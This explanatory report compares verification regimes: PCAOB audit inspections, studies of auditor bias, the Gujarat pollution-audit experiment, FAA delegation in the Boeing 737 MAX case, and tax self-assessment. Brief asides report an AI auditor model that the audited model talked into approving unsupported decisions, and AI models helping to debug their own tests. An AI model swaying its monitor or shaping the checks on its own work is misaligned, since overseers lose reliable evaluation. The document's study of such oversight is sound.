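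**The oversight board.** The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that answers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and imposes penalties. Public companies fund it through a compulsory fee, so no company can punish the board by withdrawing its money. Inspections work against all five threats by making a bad audit more likely to be discovered, but they don't remove any of the auditor's reasons for doing one.

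None of these rules changed who pays the auditor. An audit committee may be a better customer than a chief executive, but the money still comes from the company, and a firm that gives an unwelcome opinion can still lose the work. (The same question about payment arises for outside evaluators of AI models.)

### The board's record and its position in 2026

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* explains that this means the auditor did not obtain enough suitable evidence to support its opinion. A deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong, as PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte.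 The inspectors mostly check the auditor's work and do not repeat it.

The latest results are much better than those of a few years ago. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives figures from 780 audits at 143 firms:

| Firms inspected | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected annually | 52% | 18% |
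| Smaller US firms outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |
| All firms | 38% | 23% |

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. Their deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. In 2025, the firms' rates ranged from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 13% at KPMG.

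Some observers doubt that audits improved so much in a year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the trend since 2022 would have brought the Big Four to 17%, and criticizes the board for publishing no study to explain the better result. In October 2026, the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still working to identify the causes.

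Ellis (2026) reports that the PCAOB's leadership was replaced and its budget cut under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration. Its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed enforcement actions over audits that year before her departure and 5 afterwards. Logothetis became chair in February 2026, and by June he was planning to revamp the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). A new standard for audit firms' internal quality control is due to take effect on December 15, 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*).

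Better audits and gentler inspectors would both lower the deficiency rate, so the rate alone can't show which happened. The results were uneven, which is some evidence that inspectors didn't become gentler in general. Non-US firms in the global networks got slightly worse, and BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two US firms by size, still had deficiencies in about a third of their inspected audits. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) puts the rate for audits of brokerage firms at 66%. But inspectors could have become gentler with just the largest firms. The figures also don't represent all audits, because the board selects most of the audits it inspects for their risk. A firm that knows in advance which audits will be inspected can also prepare, as KPMG did with leaked inspection lists.

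### Do consulting fees corrupt audits?

Congress banned consulting on the assumption that consulting fees made auditors more lenient. By then, two studies using newly disclosed fee data had reached opposite conclusions about whether they did.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, looked for two signs that companies were manipulating their profits. One was profit that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, and the other was large "discretionary accruals". Accruals are the part of reported profit that a company has not yet received or paid in cash, and the discretionary part is whatever a statistical model can't explain from the company's ordinary business. Companies showed more of both signs when they paid their auditors more for non-audit services, and less when they paid higher audit fees.

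DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, instead examined companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that a company can survive the coming year is supposed to say so in a "going concern" opinion, which can frighten off lenders and customers. If consulting fees bought leniency, auditors who earned more of them should have given fewer such warnings. The study found no significant relationship between the fees and the warnings, and suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

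These results may be compatible. An auditor who lets a doubtful estimate pass takes a small risk that probably no one will ever notice, whereas failing to warn about a company that then goes bankrupt is a conspicuous mistake. Fees could therefore influence how auditors treat doubtful estimates without influencing the opinions that are easiest to check later. But the finding on earnings is the less secure one. Companies that buy a lot of consulting may be growing or restructuring, which itself affects accruals. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew reanalysed the question in 2003 and found that the result depended on how the study measured accruals and fees.

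Andersen's fate is hard to reconcile with the argument that concern for reputation keeps auditors honest. The scandal destroyed the firm, but the risk of that didn't make Andersen speak up. One reason may be that Enron made up most of the job of the partner in charge of its audit, even though the firm had thousands of other clients.

Neither study could test the effect of companies paying for their own audits, because every company in both samples did so.

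### Bias without an intention to please

The fee studies treat leniency as a choice an auditor makes after weighing fees against risks. Psychologists have proposed that much of it isn't a choice. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction", meaning that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

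Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested in three experiments whether working for a company biases an auditor's judgment of its accounts. In the first, 139 professional auditors at a Big Four firm read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is modest, but the conditions made bias harder to detect, because the auditors had all recently come from Andersen and had signed a consent form that mentioned "auditor independence and bias".

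The other two experiments used members of the public, mostly young adults, in groups of four. A buyer and a seller negotiated over an invented company, each with an agent who first advised them on its value. Each agent then gave the experimenter a private valuation, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Nobody gained by skewing this figure, because the buyer and seller never saw it and the agent earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of experts had given the company.

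The agents' private valuations still favored their clients. In the second experiment, the average private valuation was $17.6 million from sellers' agents and $9.8 million from buyers' agents, a gap of nearly $8 million. The experiment also varied whether agents earned a fixed fee, a share of the result or the chance of future business, but this made no significant difference to the private valuations. In the third experiment, every agent received a fixed fee, and a gap of about $5 million remained. Whether agents had got to know their clients or never met them made no significant difference either.

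The agents did suspect that their role had affected them. In the second experiment, they rated its influence on their private valuations at an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But when asked for an amount, sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates explain only $1 million of the gap, or about an eighth. The agents were partly aware of the bias but mostly unaware of its size, and someone who underestimates a bias that much will not correct for it properly.

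The reward for accuracy was only $3, and because every agent was eligible for it, the experiments show that bias can survive such a reward but not how much the reward reduced it. With only 56 agents spread over six conditions, the experiments could easily have missed a real effect of money or friendship. The agents had also begun by taking a side, which makes this a better test of the advocacy threat than of ordinary auditing.

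If the results hold for auditors, disclosing a conflict or asking auditors to examine their consciences will not do much. An assessor without a salary can't be assumed to be independent either. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a small experiment in which one AI model judged whether another model's decisions complied with a policy. When the other model could not reply, the auditor approved none of 25 unsupported decisions. When it could reply, it persuaded the auditor to approve about 12% of them without supplying new evidence. A reminder to stay independent reduced this to 4%.

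### The Gujarat experiment

To learn how being paid by clients affects auditors, researchers need to compare them with auditors whom clients don't pay. Credit rating agencies allow this kind of comparison, because some charge the companies they rate and others charge investors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Strobl and Xia, which found that the two kinds of agency disagreed more about a company when the agency it paid had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues went further by changing the rules for auditors in a randomised experiment.

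Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution in Gujarat, India, have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, a stricter rotation rule than the one three former SEC chairmen unsuccessfully urged Congress to adopt in 2002.

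It still worked badly. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and some audits reportedly cost as little as 10,000, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system, which made four changes:

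- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. These second measurements, called back-checks, came without warning.
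- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers compared readings for each pollutant $p$:

$$\Delta_p = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{back-check reading}}{\text{standard deviation of back-check readings}}$$

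They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero means that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average. Averaging is important because a factory's emissions vary from day to day, so a single reading that differs from its back-check proves little. An auditor whose readings are consistently lower than the back-checks is probably underreporting emissions.

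Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of the factories as within the legal limit and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found that 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

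Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, though suspiciously many particle readings were still just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Some of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and limiting the influence of extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Accurate reports probably changed these factories' behaviour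 most because the regulator was most likely to punish them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

### Which change did the work?

Every factory in the new system got four changes at once. Its auditors were paid by someone other than the factory, earned nearly twice the usual fee, had no say in which factories they audited and faced surprise checks. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that ending payment by clients makes auditors honest by itself. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant splitting the factories into 16 groups of about 30, and groups that small are too few for reliable estimates.

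The changes also depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors paid centrally would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Without back-checks, auditors might keep the higher pay and not do better audits. Randomly assigned auditors paid 15,000 rupees still couldn't afford to take the measurements. Each change might therefore do little alone but a great deal in combination, and if so, no fixed share of the improvement can be attributed to it.

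There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reports became more accurate in the first year, before accuracy pay began, so accuracy pay wasn't essential to the improvement. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after falling during the first year. This suggests that it helped, though the researchers did not randomise it separately and something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately after a recent back-check at one of their factories, which is tentative evidence that checking has some effect even when the factory pays the auditor.

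Auditors in Gujarat responded strongly to incentives, which is consistent with Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman because the two studies concern different kinds of misreporting. An auditor who writes down a reading without taking it knows what he is doing, and can stop when it no longer benefits him. An agent who sincerely overvalues a company can't make that choice, because he believes his own valuation. The Gujarat reform also replaced the relationship between auditor and client, which the laboratory experiments left in place.

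Company accounts involve both kinds of misreporting, and back-checks suit only one of them. A second team can recount the stock in a warehouse as easily as it can remeasure waste water, but if it puts a different value on an asset that nobody trades, the gap may reflect only a difference of opinion. Duflo and colleagues also point out that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so random assignment would probably have to last longer than the single year they used.

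## Delegated aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Many of the engineers who approve the design of an American airliner work for its manufacturer, whereas auditors at least work for a different firm from the one they examine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, delegates its power of approval to these engineers. Flying became extremely safe under this arrangement, but the arrangement also let a dangerous flight-control system into service on the Boeing 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

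### How the FAA delegates

An airliner needs a type certificate, which covers its design, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the particular finished airplane is safe to operate. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer has to show that the design meets a long list of rules, and someone has to check the evidence for each one. US law lets the FAA delegate these checks to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years.

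The FAA created the current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005 and put it fully into effect in 2009. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, ODA expanded the range of tasks that companies could approve and the number of companies that could approve them. Each company sets up a unit of its own employees, whom it continues to pay but who act for the FAA when they decide whether something complies with its regulations. Boeing called these employees "authorized representatives" when it was developing the MAX.

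The FAA intended to delegate designs that were low-risk or well understood and to keep new or safety-critical ones for its own engineers. On the MAX, it first delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show compliance, and later delegated more, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities produced the review, which describes the delegated share of individual approvals only as "a high percentage". Boeing's ODA organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers.

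### The case for delegation

The people who best understand a flight-control computer are usually the ones who designed it. A regulator that wanted to check everything itself would have to hire many of them away from manufacturers, and they would gradually lose touch with the latest designs. The amount of work is also enormous, since certifying a major airliner typically takes about five years and produces many long documents. For these reasons, most aviation authorities delegate some of the certification work.

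The safety record is the best evidence that delegated certification can work. In October 2019, after both MAX crashes, the joint review put the worldwide five-year average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. One passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in more than ten years. Better pilot training and air traffic control also contributed to that record, and delegation is so common that there is little to compare it with. As with Energy Star, a good record may owe as much to makers who build good products as to the process that checks them. But crashes would very likely be more frequent if the process often approved dangerous designs. The joint review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety, provided the regulator stays properly involved.

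### What MCAS did and how it grew

The MAX is the fourth generation of an airplane that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines, mounted in a different position, to compete with the Airbus A320neo. These changed how the airplane handled, and in some steep, high-speed turns it might not have met the FAA's rules without help from software. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

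Test flights then showed that the airplane also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to those conditions and let it move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees per activation instead of 0.6. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, wrote in its covering letter that MCAS had gone from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed.

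Boeing relied on pilots to correct any false activation. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a problem and three to react, and Boeing assumed the same four seconds in its design. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move only about 1.1 degrees before the pilot responded, which should have been easy to correct. The joint review found no studies to support the FAA's figures. Airline pilots in a NASA study had taken substantially longer, even when they expected something to go wrong. If a pilot took ten seconds to respond, the redesigned MCAS would have completed a full activation.

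How safe a system has to be depends on how engineers classify its failures. Boeing put the relevant failure of MCAS in the "hazardous" class, which allows a probability of at most one in ten million per flight hour. The next class up, "catastrophic", allows one in a billion. To meet the lower standard, Boeing assumed that the airplane would be in the relevant flight conditions only a thousandth of the time:

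$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7}$$

On this reasoning, the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The joint review objected that this was not standard practice, and that Boeing had taken the one-in-a-thousand figure from guidance meant for choosing test flights, not for deciding how reliable a system needs to be.

### What the FAA knew

The House committee's investigators reconstructed what people inside Boeing had learned about MCAS and how much of it they passed on.

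| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Investigators found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, though at least four delegates knew |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because a "new function" might require more certification and training. A delegate agreed | Investigators found no evidence that the delegate told the FAA |
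| March 2016 | Hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The officials who agreed to remove it did not know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a delegate raised concerns about repeated activations and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues discounted them | The delegate did not tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAXs. A delegate agreed to delay the repair until 2020 | Boeing acknowledged the fault only after the first crash |

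Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that FAA test pilots knew of the redesign by the summer of 2016, and that Boeing mentioned it in briefings but minimised its importance. The FAA's certification engineers still did not fully understand MCAS. They had originally kept the job of reviewing its safety documents, but later delegated that too. They received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. The committee accepts that some of the delegates' omissions broke no FAA rule.

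The FAA had planned to focus on whatever was new and risky, but it relied on Boeing to say which changes from earlier models were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one of them. Boeing's own reporting therefore determined which of its judgments the FAA would examine.

### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An extra pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to switch off the electric power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention switching off the power, which had solved the problem. The next day, with a different crew, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The airplane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff,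 killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA soon reminded airlines how to handle a runaway stabilizer, and in January 2019 its staff finally questioned Boeing about MCAS in detail. They concluded in a report that Boeing's safety assessment was too unclear and incomplete for an independent reviewer to fully understand MCAS from it. FAA managers were still reviewing this report on March 10, when a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The airplane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. It never finalised the report, which its managers considered "overtaken by events".

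### Pressure on the delegates

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its delegates. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% said they worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, and delegates with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But delegates had little to gain by reporting pressure to the employer responsible for it, so their answers are better evidence than a denial would have been.

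Other evidence supports the survey's findings. Gates quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general on cases in which managers pushed for quick approval "without sufficient time to perform a review". According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA later proposed a $1.07 million penalty in a case involving Boeing's South Carolina factory. The agency alleged that some delegates had reported to managers outside the approved structure, and that Boeing had pressured or interfered with delegates between September 2018 and May 2019, a period that included both MAX crashes.

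Some delegates also had to check their own work, which accountants would call a self-review threat. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from an engineer who had to test engines on the FAA's behalf and also prepare those engines to pass, much as AI models now help to debug their own tests. He said this would "cross a line that should not be crossed". The inspector general asked the FAA to look into a similar conflict at Boeing, where delegates who judged compliance could also finalise details of the design.

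In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of employees in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

### What went wrong?

The main investigations agree on most of the facts but emphasise different causes. The House report stresses conflicts of interest and concealment. The joint review focuses more on the FAA's staff shortage and on safety documents that nobody had brought together. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, published in February 2021, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process dealt poorly with new technology in old models. The committee's senior Republicans had also stressed that the FAA followed its process, and said the assumptions needed re-examining, as AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves,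 Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* reports. Republicans on the committee called the House report partisan.

A conflict of interest would explain why a delegate agreed to play down MCAS in 2013 and why another accepted a three-year wait for the alert. It explains two other episodes less well. In 2015, a delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 a delegate warned about faulty readings and repeated activations. Working for Boeing had not stopped delegates from noticing the danger or raising it with colleagues. The conflict of interest may have discouraged them from going to the FAA, but so did Boeing's procedures, which required delegates to try to solve a problem inside the company before they involved the FAA's experts.

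Boeing withheld important information. The 2012 simulator result appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and Boeing found no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. It later reached a settlement with the Justice Department to avoid prosecution for misleading regulators, according to Grassley (2024). Disclosure might not have been enough, though, because some FAA staff knew about the redesign and the certification engineers still didn't understand its risks.

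The FAA was short of expertise. It had two technical staff for each Boeing airliner programme, some of them new engineers, and very few specialists in how pilots interact with machines. Members of the joint review, who had examined the certification documents, believed in hindsight that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. But more experts would help only if managers listened to them. The House report describes FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787 airliner's lightning protection.

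Testimony from Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, is part of the evidence that the safety analysis was too fragmented. He told investigators that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. If that is true, concealment from the regulator can't explain why he didn't know, because he was one of Boeing's own senior managers. After 346 deaths, he had good reason to say he hadn't known, but the joint review reached a similar conclusion from the documents. These described MCAS in pieces, partly as revisions to paperwork for the previous 737, and never evaluated it as a complete function.

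If engineers with no connection to Boeing had reviewed the same safety assessment, they could not have fully understood MCAS from it, according to the FAA's own unfinished report. They would probably also have accepted the four-second assumption, since it came from FAA guidance. This was a shared error, like the one in Hubble's mirror, which was shaped and tested with the same misassembled instrument. If those engineers had seen the 2012 simulator result, they would have had a specific reason to doubt the four-second assumption.

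The most direct reason the FAA missed the flaw therefore seems to be that information was missing and scattered. Boeing's financial interest probably explains much of why it was missing, but removing that interest would not by itself have produced a safety assessment that anyone could follow.

### Reform and the door plug

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move flight controls without a command from the pilots. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical new design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. It must also approve individual delegates, and it can fine managers who interfere with them.

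The Act also called for an expert panel, which reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, drew on over 250 interviews, and finished in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* found that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation by reorganising how it managed its delegates, but could still punish them through their salaries and layoff rankings. Boeing's engineering union described a similar case, reported in The Columbian's *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says*. The union said that two delegates insisted in 2022 that Boeing re-evaluate earlier work on two airliners. The FAA backed them, and the following year Boeing gave both men poor performance reviews.

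On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of a MAX 9 in flight, killing nobody. The bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing, so this was a failure of manufacturing rather than design. It is weak evidence against delegation, because the FAA had not let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX since 2019. The airplane was a few months old, so the FAA itself must have issued its certificate, without detecting that workers had left out the bolts much earlier.

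The FAA responded by capping production at 38 MAXs a month, according to the Centre for Aviation's *US FAA to allow limited delegation to Boeing for airworthiness certificates* (2025), and putting more inspectors in the factory. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General judged the FAA's own oversight of Boeing's production ineffective and made 16 recommendations in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). It found that the FAA still had difficulty dealing with allegations of undue pressure.

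### Giving the authority back

The FAA had withdrawn Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems. It has since returned the power for both models in stages. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 airplanes on alternating weeks. FAA (2025) explained that this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. FAA (2026) reported that eight months of data showed "comparable production quality findings" whoever issued the certificates. On July 20, 2026, Boeing regained the power to certify all MAX and 787 airplanes, while the FAA continued its inspections and audits.

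Alternating weeks gave the FAA a direct comparison that it had lacked. Similar numbers of findings suggest that Boeing's delegates were about as strict as the FAA's inspectors, but only if the findings were defects that each side found before signing. If they came from the FAA's general monitoring of the factory, similar numbers would be expected anyway, because the same workers built the airplanes in both kinds of week. The announcement gives no figures and doesn't specify the type of finding. Boeing's delegates also knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was watching closely.

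The comparison also covers only individual airplanes, whereas MCAS was approved at the design stage. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 remain open, including one to update the rule for certifying new versions of old airplanes. The FAA renewed Boeing's overall ODA for three years from June 2025.

### When delegation has worked

Delegation has worked best when the regulator decides what it needs to examine. Some foreign authorities publish criteria for this decision, usually based on how critical or novel an item is and on past experience. According to the joint review, MCAS should have counted as novel because it worked so differently from an earlier version on a military tanker. Most of an airliner does not raise this problem. The review found no fault, for example, with how the FAA had certified the MAX's new electronically controlled spoilers or its ability to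 fly in icing conditions.

The regulator also needs enough expertise to question the work it delegates, which is difficult because a shortage of experts is a large part of why it delegates. An agency can safely delegate far more checking than it could do itself, but only if its own engineers can recognise a poor safety assessment and have time to read it. The gap in expertise may be wider between AI models and the people who check them than between manufacturers and regulators. The regulator also needs one document that describes how a system works as a whole, and someone has to update it whenever the design changes.

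Delegates need to be able to tell the regulator what they know. Boeing's own employees had already identified the danger in their warnings of 2015 and 2016, so this might have been the easiest way to prevent the crashes. The expert panel's finding about salaries and layoffs matters even after the reforms, because a right to call the FAA is less useful if the company can cut the caller's pay.

Finally, a company has to expect to lose its certification authority if it misuses it. Fines alone are unlikely to deter misuse. In 2015, Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases, some of which involved delegates who had represented Boeing's interests instead of the FAA's. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations. After the crashes, Boeing took about seven years to regain full authority to certify its own finished MAXs.

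## Tax self-assessment, third-party reporting and random audits

The FAA oversees a few large manufacturers and can station inspectors in their factories, but a tax authority deals with millions of people and can examine only a small number of them closely. Many countries therefore rely on self-assessment. Each person or firm adds up its income, calculates the tax due and pays it, and the authority accepts the figure unless it finds a reason to question it. The authority never audits most returns, so in practice they are self-certifications.

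Tax returns are probably the largest body of measured evidence on what people say about themselves when money is at stake. Returns contain exact figures, which an auditor can compare with bank statements and receipts. Some tax authorities also audit randomly chosen filers, which shows how honest ordinary filers are, and a few have let economists randomly vary the threat of an audit. One experiment of this kind, in Chile, covered more than 400,000 firms.

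### When cheating pays

The standard economic model of tax evasion comes from Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo (1972), who treated filing a tax return as a gamble. Shlomo Yitzhaki (1974) revised it to fit the many tax laws that base the penalty on the tax evaded rather than the income hidden.

Suppose a filer evades an amount of tax $E$. The authority audits with probability $p$, and an audit always finds the evasion. If there is no audit, the filer gains $E$. If there is one, the filer has to pay the tax after all, plus a penalty of $f$ times $E$, and ends up $fE$ worse off than an honest filer would. The expected gain is

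$$(1-p)E - pfE$$

which is positive whenever

$$p < \frac{1}{1+f}$$

A risk-neutral filer, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome, should therefore evade whenever the chance of an audit is below $1/(1+f)$.

| Penalty, as a share of the tax evaded | Audit probability needed to deter evasion |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 900% | 10% |

The first two rows are the usual American penalties, 20% for carelessness or a substantial understatement and 75% for fraud. But the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits well under 1% of individual returns. Even if it audited 1%, the penalty would have to be 99 times the tax evaded to make honesty pay. (Many authorities charge less to people who confess before an audit, an option that the model leaves out.)

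Most people dislike risk, but that doesn't rescue the model. Below the same threshold, even a cautious filer should evade a little, because a small enough bet at favourable odds is worth taking. Caution only limits the amount. Economists often represent moderate caution with logarithmic utility, which means that losing half your income hurts as much as doubling it pleases. For such a person, the best amount of tax to evade is

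$$E = \frac{1-p(1+f)}{f}\,Y$$

up to the full amount owed, where $Y$ is the income left after paying all the tax honestly. If the tax is 20% of income and the penalty is 75%, the chance of an audit would have to reach about 46% before this filer declared anything at all.

### Morale or information?

Americans pay about 85% of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time, according to IRS (2024), even though this reasoning implies that almost everybody should cheat on almost everything.

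One explanation is tax morale, meaning that people may pay because they think they ought to or because they believe others do. If so, the model fails because it leaves out these motives.

The other explanation is that the audit rate is the wrong number to use for $p$. American employers report each worker's wages to the IRS, and a computer compares them with the worker's return. Economists call this third-party reporting, because the information comes from neither the taxpayer nor the tax authority. Someone who leaves out half of a salary has a tiny chance of a full audit but a very high chance of getting a letter about the difference. On this view the model may be roughly right, with $p$ close to 1 for wages and close to the audit rate for cash income.

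If morale keeps taxpayers honest, they should report cash income about as truthfully as wages, but if the reason is the information the tax authority holds, their honesty should depend on what the authority already knows.

### The Danish experiment

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested this with the Danish tax authority. They drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who had filed returns for 2006. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the other half. The people audited had not known when they filed that this would happen. The following year, the authority sent letters to randomly selected employees in both halves. It told some that they would certainly be audited, and others that half of the people who got the same letter would be. A comparison group got no letter.

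The audits found that taxpayers had evaded tax on only about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, but on roughly 40% of the income that only the taxpayers themselves reported. Overall evasion in Denmark was only around 2%, mainly because third parties reported about 95% of all income, which left people few opportunities to evade.

Both the earlier audits and the letters threatening an audit led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither affected third-party-reported income, where there was almost no evasion to remove. Whether people had self-reported income predicted evasion much better than their age, sex or marital status did.

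This is strong evidence against morale as the main explanation, partly because one would expect morale to work best in Denmark. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers could not randomise which income third parties reported. Self-employed people may differ from employees, and business income is harder to calculate, so some of the 40% is presumably error. But differences between people can't easily explain why a threatening letter changed one kind of entry and not the other.

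The experiment's results fit another part of Yitzhaki's model less well. In the model, a higher tax rate raises the gain from evasion and the penalty in the same proportion, so it doesn't make evasion more attractive. But it leaves people poorer, and if that makes them more cautious, they should evade less. The Danes who faced higher tax rates evaded slightly more.

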